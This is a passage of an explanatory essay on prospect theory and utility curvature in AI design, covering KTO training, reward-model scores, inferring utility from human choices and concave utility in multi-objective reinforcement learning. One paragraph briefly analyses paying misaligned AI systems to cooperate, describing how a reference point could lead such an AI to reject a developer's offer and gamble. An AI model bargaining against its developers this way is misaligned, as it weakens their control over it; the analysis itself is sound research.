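If people cared only about their total wealth, Rabin's theorem would make their caution about small bets very hard to explain. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people instead judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have. They called this account prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it and estimated its parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students. In their formula, the value of gaining or losing x dollars is:

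v(gain of x) = x^0.88

v(loss of x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before, for both gains and losses. The curve is therefore concave above the reference point and convex below it. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion. Gaining $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5, so a coin flip that risks losing $100 must offer a gain of 100 × 2.25^(1/0.88), or about $251, to break even in value.

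That ratio of 2.51 is the same for bets of every size. Someone with this value function refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,600. Loss aversion can therefore make someone cautious about small bets without making them absurdly cautious about large ones.

The students' answers also depended on the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman offered them an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, and asked what prize would make an even chance of losing $50 equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so the students wanted a prize $62 larger to make up for a loss $30 larger. The researchers then added $70 to the fixed outcomes, so that neither bet could lose money. This time the students wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference. An extra $70 hardly changes anyone's total wealth, so a smooth utility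 function of wealth can't explain the change in their answers.

### Weighting probabilities

Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated c at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain then has a weight of 0.13, and a 95% chance has a weight of 0.79. The next table lists the sure gain or loss that the median student considered equal in value to each gamble.

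| Gamble | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $100 | $14 | $78 |
| Lose $100 | −$8 | −$84 |

The students valued an unlikely gain, worth $5 on average, at more than $5, and would have paid more than $5 to avoid an unlikely loss. They were cautious about likely gains, but preferred to gamble when a loss was likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

The 1979 theory weighted each outcome's probability separately, which can make a person prefer an option that is always worse. Take a lottery with 20 equally likely prizes, from $80 to $99. If every 5% chance has a weight of about 0.13, the lottery has a value of about 137, against 57.5 for a sure $100, although it always pays less. The 1992 version, called cumulative prospect theory, ranks the outcomes first. The weight of a gain is the weight given to the chance of doing at least that well minus the weight given to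 the chance of doing better. For losses, the ranking starts from the worst outcome. The 20 weights in the lottery then add up to 1, so the sure $100 has the higher value.

With these weights, the gain that offsets an even chance of losing $100 rises from $251 to $274, but the median student asked for only $202. The formula with median parameters is therefore a rough guide, even for the students who supplied the data.

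### How well the findings have held up

The students in the 1992 experiment received $25 whatever they chose, so their gains and losses were hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman address this limitation by citing an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Those students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its average payoff, but they showed little caution about likely gains. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this lack of caution to the method, since Kachelmeier and Shehata asked for selling prices, which tend to be higher than the values implied by people's choices.

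In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker. In 2024 Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles and found an average multiplier of about 1.96. Individuals are harder to predict. When students in the 1992 study valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55.

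The weighting function also depends on how people learn the odds. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn the odds by repeated sampling tend to choose as if they gave rare events too little weight. Most people learn about an AI system by using it, so a weighting function estimated from stated probabilities may describe their choices badly.

### Describing people and directing machines

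Developers can use prospect theory to model the people an AI system learns from. If a user turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, a system that models the user with concave utility alone will infer that the value of each additional dollar falls quickly for that user. A system that also models loss aversion can account for the refusal without that inference. The system doesn't have to be loss-averse itself.

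The value function can also be given to the machine as its own objective. In reinforcement learning, an agent normally maximises its average total reward. In 2016 Prashanth L. A. and colleagues replaced that average with the value that cumulative prospect theory assigns to the whole distribution of totals. Their method runs a policy many times, sorts the totals and weights each by its rank. It then makes small random changes to the policy's parameters to find which direction improves the result. They tested it on simulated traffic lights.

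For example, if four runs of a policy end at 40, 10, −10 and −20 relative to the reference point, the average is 5, so an agent that maximises the average prefers the policy to one that always ends at the reference point. In prospect theory, the runs' decision weights are about 0.29, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.29, so the best and worst runs count most. With the 1992 value function, the policy scores −3.5, so a prospect-theory agent rejects it.

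An agent of this kind can also abandon its plans. Suppose it has a 10% chance of reaching a door, behind which it can take either $20 or a 10% chance of $100. At the start, the plan to gamble offers a 1% chance of $100. That chance has a weight of 0.055, which gives the plan a value of 3.2. The plan to take the $20 has a value of only 2.6, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it reaches the door, the sure $20 has a value of 14.0 and the gamble 10.7, so it takes the $20. Many standard algorithms plan backwards, choosing the best later actions first and basing earlier choices on them. Here they would plan to take the $20, which the agent would reject at the start. A designer who uses cumulative prospect theory therefore also has to decide whether the agent should stick to its original plan.

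### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training method for language models based on Kahneman and Tversky's model of human value. Most methods that train language models on human feedback use people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the language model on these comparisons without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable, which are cheaper to collect.

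The method measures how far training has changed the probability of each answer:

r = ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

An answer that has become ten times as likely has an r of 2.3. The reference point, z₀, is the average r of the answers that the trained model itself would produce. Each example then has a value:

Desirable answer: λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

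Undesirable answer: λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U weight the two kinds of example. The loss for each example is its λ minus its value, so training raises the average value. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the sigmoid because the original power function made training numerically unstable. The sigmoid has a similar S shape, concave above the reference point and convex below it.

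The reference point z₀ discourages changes that make a desirable answer more likely but also raise r for the model's answers in general, because z₀ then rises too and the value doesn't improve. Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling many answers, which is slow, so the researchers instead match each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and replace any negative average with zero.

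KTO leaves out much of prospect theory. It has no probability weighting, because people don't see the full range of answers a model could give. The multipliers for desirable and undesirable examples are both 1 by default, so there is no loss aversion either. When one kind of example is rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest that tasks such as preventing toxic answers may need more weight on undesirable examples.

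In comparisons judged by GPT-4, KTO alone beat DPO alone on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the difference was statistically significant for the smallest and largest. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. KTO also matched or beat DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples.

They then varied the method on Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of the open model Mistral 7B. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

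| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve concave throughout | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with λ_D halved | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with λ_D doubled | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The S-shaped curve did better than a concave one, and halving λ_D, which makes undesirable examples count twice as much as desirable ones, greatly reduced performance on the reasoning tasks. The S shape probably did better because the data are noisy. With the S-shaped curve and β at 0.1, a desirable answer whose r is 50 below the reference point influences training only about 1/38 as much as one at the reference point. With the concave curve, it has about twice as much influence as one at the reference point. An answer to which the model gives such a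 low probability may be mislabeled, so ignoring it can help. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO may also ignore difficult examples that the model needs.

In this result, the S-shaped curve determines how strongly each training example changes the model, and giving up on a hopeless example may only discard a labelling error. If the curve is applied to people's losses, giving up on the worst case means abandoning someone. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent should have S-shaped utility over outcomes.

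Later comparisons have been mixed. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes another training method and reports that it beat KTO on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) tested KTO, DPO and three other methods on emotional-support conversations. All five worked, and some did better than DPO. The KTO data came from splitting preference pairs, so the comparison didn't test KTO's main practical advantage, which is learning from unpaired feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves conclude that no single loss function of this kind is best in every setting.

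### How prospect theory concentrates harm

Concave utility makes an agent spread unavoidable losses across its objectives, while prospect theory's value function makes it concentrate them. If an agent must lose 100 units in total from two objectives, prospect theory's function gives about −129 for losing all 100 from one and about −141 for losing 50 from each, so the agent sacrifices one objective to protect the other. Dividing the same loss evenly among ten objectives is worse still, at about −171. A squared penalty, which is concave, gives −10,000 for the concentrated loss and −5,000 for the even split between two objectives, so the agent prefers the even split.

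The exponent causes this, because each further unit lost on an objective hurts less than the one before. The loss multiplier doesn't affect the comparison, since it scales both totals equally. The same curvature makes people gamble to avoid a sure loss. A sure loss of 50 scores −70, while an even chance of losing 100 or nothing scores −65 before probability weighting.

Vaidanis, Stavrou and Kountouris (2025) state in *Goal-Oriented Semantic Resource Allocation with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* that an agent dividing a budget among several risky sources of value generally does best by putting everything into one source when it is below its reference point, and by spreading the budget evenly when it is above. When they divided transmission power among six wireless users, they chose a different value function, which keeps loss aversion but is concave for both gains and losses.

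A designer who wants balance needs the same combination. One such function, for a gain or loss of x, is:

v(gain of x) = 1 − e^(−x/100)

v(loss of x) = −2 × (e^(x/100) − 1)

The function falls twice as steeply just below the reference point as it rises just above, and it gets steeper as losses grow. Losing 100 on one objective scores −3.44, while losing 50 on each of two objectives scores −2.59 in total, so the agent spreads the loss. Researchers have tried some functions with a similar shape in gridworld agents. But like the squared penalty, this function lets an outsider gain leverage over the agent by pushing one objective far below its reference point.

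Even this shape doesn't guarantee that the worst-off get the most help. In simulations by Vaidanis and colleagues, when there was too little power to bring any user up to the reference point, users with middling connections received the most. A unit of power does less for a user with a very weak connection, and this difference can outweigh the greater value of helping that user.

### What a reference point decides

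Changing the reference point can reverse a decision even when the available outcomes stay the same. For example, suppose a flood threatens 100 houses, and an agent can either save 50 for certain or take an even chance of saving all 100 or none. The table gives the value of each option under the 1992 value function, without probability weighting.

| Reference point | Save 50 for certain | Even chance of 100 or none | Choice |
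|---|---|---|---|
| No houses saved | 31.3 | 28.8 | Save 50 |
| 50 houses saved | 0 | −19.5 | Save 50 |
| All houses saved | −70.4 | −64.7 | Gamble |

The decision therefore depends on whether the engineer describes the flood as a loss from the town's normal state or describes each rescue as a gain. An AI with a concave utility function of the number of houses saved would choose to save 50 under either description.

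The reference point also affects the proposal to pay misaligned AI systems for cooperating. If an AI regards Thornley and MacAskill's $394 as its own and the developer offers only $200, the AI treats the offer as a loss of $194. With a reference point of $394, the $200 scores −232 and an even chance of $394 or nothing scores −216, so the AI gambles. With a reference point of zero, the two options score 106 and 96, so it takes the $200. If the reference point follows promises, a broken promise could make a cautious system reckless. CARA preferences over total wealth don't have this problem.

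With two objectives, loss aversion puts a kink in the indifference curve at the reference point. An agent that scores each objective separately with the 1992 function would need to gain 2.51 units of helpfulness to give up one unit of safety, and 2.51 units of safety to give up one unit of helpfulness, so it tends to keep the current arrangement. This is useful if that arrangement is acceptable and changes are hard to undo, but harmful if it is bad, because the agent will turn down many improvements that involve a loss on some objective.

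### Whether to build in a human bias

Tversky and Kahneman present prospect theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory". It is meant to predict what people choose, and doesn't imply that they choose well. So evidence that people are loss-averse isn't by itself a reason to make an AI loss-averse.

There are better reasons to treat some losses as especially bad. A family that loses its home may suffer more than another family would benefit from getting one, and an AI system acting for both should take that into account. It can do so by including the family's history in its description of the outcome. Its decision then depends on what happens to the family, not on whether an engineer calls the change a loss or a smaller gain.

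Probability weighting is harder to defend as a goal for a machine. With the 1992 estimate for losses, removing a 1% chance of a loss reduces the loss's decision weight by 0.040, while cutting a 50% chance of the same loss to 45% reduces it by 0.031. An agent with these weights that can do only one of the two will remove the 1% chance, although cutting the 50% chance to 45% prevents five times as many losses on average.

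The weights would also make an agent keep checking its own work for longer. In the earlier paperclip example, where each tenfold cut in the chance of failure lowered utility by 0.001, the agent stopped at 0.1%. If failure is a loss with a value of −1 and the agent uses the 1992 weights, the next check is worth 0.0067 and the one after that 0.0014, so it makes both before stopping. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warn that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. A machine that followed the formula literally would always overweight them.

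## Inferring the shape of a utility function from human choices

A designer who wants an AI system to balance objectives as people would has to infer the shape of people's utility functions from their choices. Some kinds of choice reveal only trade-off rates, while others also reveal curvature. The comparisons most developers collect reveal less than one might infer from the resulting scores.

### Trade-off rates

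Suppose someone has 2 units of x and 6 units of y, and would give up y for a little more x at a rate of 1.5 to 1. If their utility has the Cobb-Douglas form, x^a × y^(1−a), their marginal rate of substitution is:

(a / (1 − a)) × (y / x)

Here y/x is 3, so a/(1 − a) is 0.5, which makes the exponents 1/3 for x and 2/3 for y. These exponents determine the rate at every other combination. With 4 units of each, the rate should be 0.5. If the person says 1 instead, no Cobb-Douglas function fits both answers. A weighted sum doesn't fit them either, because it requires the same rate at both points.

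The constant-elasticity family can fit both answers. Its rate is the same expression with y/x raised to the power 1 − ρ. An answer of 1 at (4, 4) implies equal weights, and the answer of 1.5 at (2, 6) then implies a ρ of about 0.63. But fitting two answers with two adjustable parameters doesn't test the formula. A question at (8, 8) would, because every function in the family has the same rate there as at (4, 4).

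The wording of the question also affects the estimate. If the person meant that they would give up 1.5 units of y for one whole unit of x, then (2, 6) and (3, 4.5) are equally good. The exponent on x is then about 0.415, and the predicted rate at (4, 4) is 0.71. People also answer the same question differently on different days, so a designer should ask several times before rejecting the form because an answer is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

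These questions can't reveal the curvature of utility, however many the person answers, because squaring the function or taking its logarithm leaves every rate the same. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) proves a similar result for sequences of actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, applying an increasing function to the total reward never changes which behaviour is best.

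### Gambles

In the Cobb-Douglas example, one more question, this time about a gamble, can determine the curvature. Suppose a coin toss gives the person either (2, 6) or four times as much of both goods. The person is asked what multiple of (2, 6), received for certain, would be equally good. The answer differs among three utility functions that have the same indifference curves. With exponents of 1/3 and 2/3, the two outcomes have utilities in the ratio 1 to 4, so the answer is 2.5. With exponents half as large, the ratio is 1 to 2 and the answer is 2.25. With logarithmic utility, the answer is 2.

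A designer can also trace a curve without assuming a formula. The designer sets the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1. If a person values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $25, then $25 has a utility of 0.5. If they value an even chance of $25 or $100 at $56.25, then $56.25 has a utility of 0.75. These answers fit a square-root curve, and further questions can fill in the rest of the curve.

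This method assumes that people maximise expected utility. Suppose someone values each dollar equally but weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains. An even chance has a weight of 0.42, so the person values a coin toss for $100 at $42. An analyst who assumes expected utility would infer a concave utility function, roughly x^0.8, although this person's value function is linear.

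Observed behaviour is less informative than a stated point of indifference. If someone takes a sure €50 over an even chance of €150 or nothing, and their utility is a power of money, we learn only that the exponent is below 0.63. If they would also take the gamble over a sure €30, the exponent is above 0.43. Lazzati and Metelli prove that observing a person in one environment generally leaves many possible utility functions, some of which wrongly predict the person's behaviour in other environments. Observing the person in several environments rules out more of them. Their method also requires the system to know the rewards, and they leave the harder problem of learning rewards and curvature together to later work.

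### Additive structure

Choices without risk can reveal curvature if utility is a sum of separate functions, one for each good. Suppose a person's utility is √bread + √milk, but an analyst knows only that it is a sum. The analyst asks how many slices of bread would make up for having four glasses of milk instead of nine. If the person starts with no bread, they need one slice. If they start with one slice, they need four in total, and if they start with four, they need nine. Each increase in bread makes up for the same loss of milk, so the amounts 0, 1, 4 and 9 are equally spaced in utility, as they are under a square root.

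Raising this utility function to the fourth power preserves every choice, but the result is no longer a function of bread plus a function of milk. The only changes that preserve every choice and keep that form are adding constants and multiplying both functions by the same positive number.

In 1960 Gérard Debreu proved when preferences can be represented by adding up a separate utility for each good. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. If at least three goods matter, the way a person trades off the goods in any group must also stay the same however much they have of the others. AI objectives can easily break this last condition. For example, a user might accept a longer answer to get more detail if the answer is correct, but not if it is wrong.

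Two goods require a different condition. Suppose a person is indifferent between no slices with nine glasses and one slice with four glasses, and also between one slice with 16 glasses and four slices with nine glasses. A sum of separate functions, one for each good, can describe their preferences only if they are also indifferent between no slices with 16 glasses and four slices with four glasses.

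Curvature inferred from choices without risk may not match a person's attitude to risk. For example, one person might maximise the expected value of xy and another the expected value of ln x + ln y. They make the same choices when there is no risk, so this method assigns both of them logarithmic utilities for x and y, but they choose differently among gambles. The two kinds of curvature agree if a person cares only about the chances for each objective separately, not about whether the objectives succeed or fail together.

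In 1996 Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe applied the same procedure to gambles, treating the payoffs in two possible events as the two goods. Because the probabilities stay fixed, decision weights scale every step equally and cancel out, so probability weighting does not distort the estimated curvature of utility.

### Scores from the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models get their spacing from a different source, the inconsistency of people's choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, if two answers have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

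P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives this formula by assuming that a person perceives the difference in quality plus a random error with a logistic distribution. The assumed distribution affects the spacing of the scores. With logistic errors, a 99% preference implies a gap of 4.6 and a 99.9% preference a gap of 6.9. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution, scaled so that the first gap was still 4.6, the second would be only 6.1. Any curve applied to the scores therefore transforms numbers whose spacing already depends on a statistical convention.

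The utility gaps inferred from choices also reflect both how much people care and how reliably they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a common model in which a "rationality parameter" multiplies utility before it affects choice. In this model, if one person cares twice as much as another about every difference but has a rationality parameter half as large, both make each choice with the same probability, so their choices can't distinguish them.

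Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that fixing one constant determines all the scores if a chain of comparisons connects every pair of items. Developers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects answers to different prompts. Each prompt can therefore have its own arbitrary constant, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

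These constants have no effect on training that maximises the average score, because they raise the average by the same amount whatever the model does. They matter once a designer applies a curve to the scores. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 1 and 2, and two answers to another score 11 and 12. People prefer the better answer 73% of the time in both cases. After taking logarithms, the improvement is worth 0.69 on the first prompt and 0.09 on the second, so training puts about eight times as much weight on the first, although nothing in the comparisons supports this. Multiplying two such scores, as in a Cobb-Douglas function, is just as arbitrary, because the result depends on where each score's zero lies.

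### Anchors for the missing zero

Wang and colleagues set the zero point by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from each answer's score. A score of zero then means that an answer is as good as the reference. For harmlessness, the references are variations of "I can't answer that". A refusal is not a useful standard for helpfulness, so there they sample 64 answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and use an estimate of the score that 85% of its answers fall below. This reference depends on the starting model, so the zero point is higher for a more capable one. Answers worse than the reference still have negative scores, so a plain logarithm would not work, and Wang and colleagues use a curve that accepts negative numbers.

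Labellers can also set the zero point of the utility scale themselves. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let labellers reject all the answers on offer. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often labellers choose it to how often they reject everything. If they choose one answer 60% of the time, choose another 10% of the time, and reject both 30% of the time, the scores are 0.69 and −1.10. A positive score means the answer is acceptable for that prompt. The standard can differ between prompts, and Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about factual questions than creative ones.

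This zero is easy to shift by accident. Suppose labellers see one answer at a time and reject 20% of them, and a developer adjusts the sample so that half the examples are rejections. Every score then falls by 1.39 under Rho and Lee's formula, so an answer that labellers would accept 80% of the time scores zero. Rho and Lee therefore advise against rebalancing the data. In their experiments on film-review sentiment, the system accepted 70% fewer unacceptable answers when it used the zero as a cut-off.

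*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a group average as the anchor. A coding agent compares its own attempts at a task. The researchers standardise the resulting scores among attempts with the same outcome, so that the group's average is zero, and also shrink scores close to zero. An average attempt therefore gets the same score whether the whole group is good or bad. Standardising also removes information about the size of the differences. With only two attempts, the scores are essentially the same distance apart whether one was slightly better or far better.

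### Measuring how much people care

An anchor sets the zero point of a utility scale but doesn't make the distances between values reflect importance. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that labels recording only which answer is better can't always identify the best model. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another writes in a better style. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their labels are identical, so any training method gives both developers the same model, even though one of them would prefer the other model.

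Repeated comparisons could reveal how consistently people choose, but Whitfill and Slocum note that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. They instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. In two examples, the stated values were 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer and 0.13 for replacing a correct but informal explanation with a more formal one.

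The researchers then tested whether the payments helped to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which model they preferred overall. A method that used the payments picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for direct preference optimisation, which used only the labels. The two methods picked different models in 48 cases.

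Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method. The two versions produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% without. When the researchers weighted the cases by stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The version trained with payments did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. The researchers intended this trade-off, which puts more effort into improvements that people value highly.

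The payments were hypothetical. Using them to measure utility also assumes that each dollar is worth the same amount of utility. Someone with $100 and logarithmic utility of money would pay about $63 for an improvement worth 1 unit of utility but only about $86 for one worth 2. For improvements worth 0.01 and 0.02 units, the payments are close to $1 and $2, so the error is small when the payments are small relative to the person's wealth.

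*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers strength of preference from data that developers may already have, such as response times. If a person takes 1.2 seconds to choose in one comparison and 2.3 seconds in another, the method trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the rewards for the two answers in the first comparison. It ranks response times only within groups, such as those of a single labeller, because some people are faster than others. On synthetic data, it matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% as many comparisons, but the researchers simulated the response times by assuming that stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

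For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among labellers instead of response times. Agreement has the same weakness as Bradley-Terry scores, since people can all agree about trivial differences.

### Learning curves for separate objectives

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) learn how people value each feature of a decision from their choices between two patients who need a kidney. Their model first transforms each feature, such as the number of people who depend on the patient, and then combines the results to predict the choice. The transformation can be a straight line, a logarithm for diminishing returns, or a threshold. They report that their models predict choices at least as accurately as earlier models. If the model transforms each feature independently and adds the results, it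 has Debreu's additive structure, so researchers can infer the curve for each feature from choices between patients.

The rules people use may not be smooth curves. In interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants often ignored differences between patients that fell below a personal threshold. Cousins and colleagues cite people who consider only whether a patient has any dependants, not how many. A shifted logarithm, ln(1 + n), would describe these people badly, because it adds 0.69 for the first dependant and 0.92 for going from one to four, while they give the second change no weight.

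Even when the utility function has the right form, modest errors in its weights can produce larger errors in trade-off rates. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) tested a method for inferring how much a person values energy savings and comfort. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the method's average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. The true weights imply that the person would give up 0.43 units of comfort for a unit of energy savings. The estimates imply 0.30, about 30% too low, although the researchers call the estimated weights high fidelity.

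*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that overall comparisons identify only the combined utility, not the separate objectives behind it. This is a further problem for methods that start without known objectives. If one answer scores two points higher than another, the difference could come from helpfulness, safety or both. A designer who wants a different curve for each objective therefore has to measure the objectives separately or ask people about each one.

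## Concave utility in reinforcement learning agents

A designer who has chosen a concave utility function must also decide what to apply it to. A reinforcement learning agent earns rewards at many steps, and its totals vary by chance from run to run. The designer can apply the function to the reward at each step, to the totals of each run, or to the average of those totals over all runs.

Suppose an agent has two steps and can collect one unit of food or one unit of drink at each. Its utility is ln(1 + food) + ln(1 + drink).

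| Plan | Curve on each step | Curve on each run's totals | Curve on average totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, then drink | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Food twice | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Coin toss between food twice and drink twice | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.39 |

If the curve is applied to each step, every unit earns 0.69 regardless of what the agent already has, so the agent could collect food forever. If it is applied to each run's totals, only the balanced plan gets the higher score. If it is applied to averages, the coin toss scores as well as the balanced plan because it yields one unit of each good on average, even though no single run ends with both.

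Researchers call a run's total reward its return. The last column therefore shows scalarised expected returns (SER), and the column before it shows expected scalarised returns (ESR). Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call the per-step version returns of scalarised rewards (RSR). Let G be the totals of a run, r the rewards at one step, u the utility function and E an average over chance. The three criteria are:

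SER: u(E[G])

ESR: E[u(G)]

RSR: E[sum of u(r) over all steps]

A weighted sum ranks plans the same way under all three, so the choice matters only when the utility function is curved.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses a commuter to explain the difference between SER and ESR. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average journey matters and SER is suitable. If each late arrival brings a fine, every journey matters, so ESR is suitable. The per-step version suits harms that don't accumulate into something worse. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car hitting obstacles. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, but many light bumps don't add up to one hard crash.

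SER removes the caution that concave utility usually produces. With a single objective, u(E[G]) is highest wherever E[G] is highest, so the agent behaves as if its utility were linear. In the earlier choice between a sure 1% of all resources and a 10% chance of everything, an agent with utility ln(1 + 1000s) took the sure share under ESR, because it scored 2.40 and the gamble scored 0.69. Under SER, the gamble counts as an average share of 10% and scores 4.62, so the same agent gambles. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes ESR as naturally risk-aware, but reports that SER is more common in planning and reinforcement learning with several objectives. A designer who wants concave utility for safety therefore has to check which criterion the algorithm uses, as well as the utility formula.

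The two criteria can rank two policies in opposite orders. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy that averages 1.5 times as much of both objectives as its rival but has zero utility in every run. This can happen if utility is the product of the two totals. The first policy might yield three units of one objective and none of the other in each run, while its rival always yields one of each.

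### Remembering past rewards

When the utility curve is applied to the totals from a whole run, the agent has to remember what it has collected. Before it has collected anything, a unit of food or a unit of drink would add 0.69 to utility. After one unit of food, a second would add only 0.41, while a unit of drink would still add 0.69. The best action therefore depends on the agent's history, even if its surroundings look the same.

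Standard algorithms ignore this history. They rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a plan into the reward at the next step and the value of everything after it. The split works for a plain total because rewards already earned add the same amount to every option. A logarithm doesn't split this way. One unit of reward in the past and one in the future have a joint utility of ln(1 + 2), or 1.10, while their separate utilities add up to 1.39.

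The usual remedy is to include the running totals in the state, which is the information the agent uses to make its choice. The designer can then set the reward for each step equal to the increase in the utility of the totals. Food followed by more food earns 0.69 and then 0.41, which adds up to the correct 1.10. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards, an ordinary algorithm that maximises these rewards also maximises expected utility. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2023 construction by Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues that converts ESR problems into ordinary ones by enlarging the state.

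Memory makes learning slower, because the agent has more situations to learn about. A corridor with five tiles has five states. If the agent also tracks how many units it holds of each of two goods, from zero to nine, there are 500 states. Designers generally can't avoid this with a cleverer reward for each step. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a single reward that depends only on the current situation can't express most tasks with several objectives or an attitude to risk.

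### Four concave functions and a threshold rule

In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2022), Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested several concave functions in small simulated worlds. They built on multi-objective reward exponentials (MORE), a function the roboticist Matthias Rolf proposed to balance needs such as food and drink. Each function transforms the score on every objective separately and adds the results. The table gives the utility of different scores x.

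| Function | Formula | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | −e^(−x) | −20.09 | −2.72 | −0.37 | −0.00005 |
| Exponential loss aversion (ELA) | 1 − e^(−x) | −19.09 | −1.72 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) | 1 − e^(−x) + x | −22.09 | −2.72 | 1.63 | 11.00 |
| Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) | ln(1 + x) above 0, otherwise 1 − e^(−x) | −19.09 | −1.72 | 0.69 | 2.40 |
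| Squared error based alignment (SEBA), performance | x | −3 | −1 | 1 | 10 |
| SEBA, alignment | −x², for x ≤ 0 only | −9 | −1 | | |

ELA is the bounded exponential with k = 1, and MORE is the same curve lowered by 1, so the two lead to the same choices. SFELLA uses the bounded exponential for losses and the shifted logarithm, which has no ceiling, for gains. SEBA treats the agent's task as a performance objective with linear utility, and penalises the square of any violation of an alignment objective, such as not damaging things. All these functions except SEBA's linear part become steeper as losses grow, so they make an agent spread losses across its objectives, unlike prospect theory's value function.

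Smith and colleagues call this "soft maximin", because the lowest-scoring objective dominates the total without deciding it alone. Its influence depends on the units used for the scores. Under SFELLA, a gain of 4.6 on one objective makes up for a loss of 1 on another. A loss of 2 requires a gain of about 594, and a loss of 3 requires about 194 million. The researchers designed the function for scores between about −3 and 3, but the scores in their tests varied much more widely.

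The main alternative was thresholded lexicographic ordering, developed by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. An agent following this rule first tries to reach a minimum alignment score, then picks the best-performing option among those that reach it. Below the threshold, no gain in performance makes up for any loss of alignment, so the marginal rate of substitution is undefined. Above it, the agent gives up any amount of surplus alignment for a little more performance.

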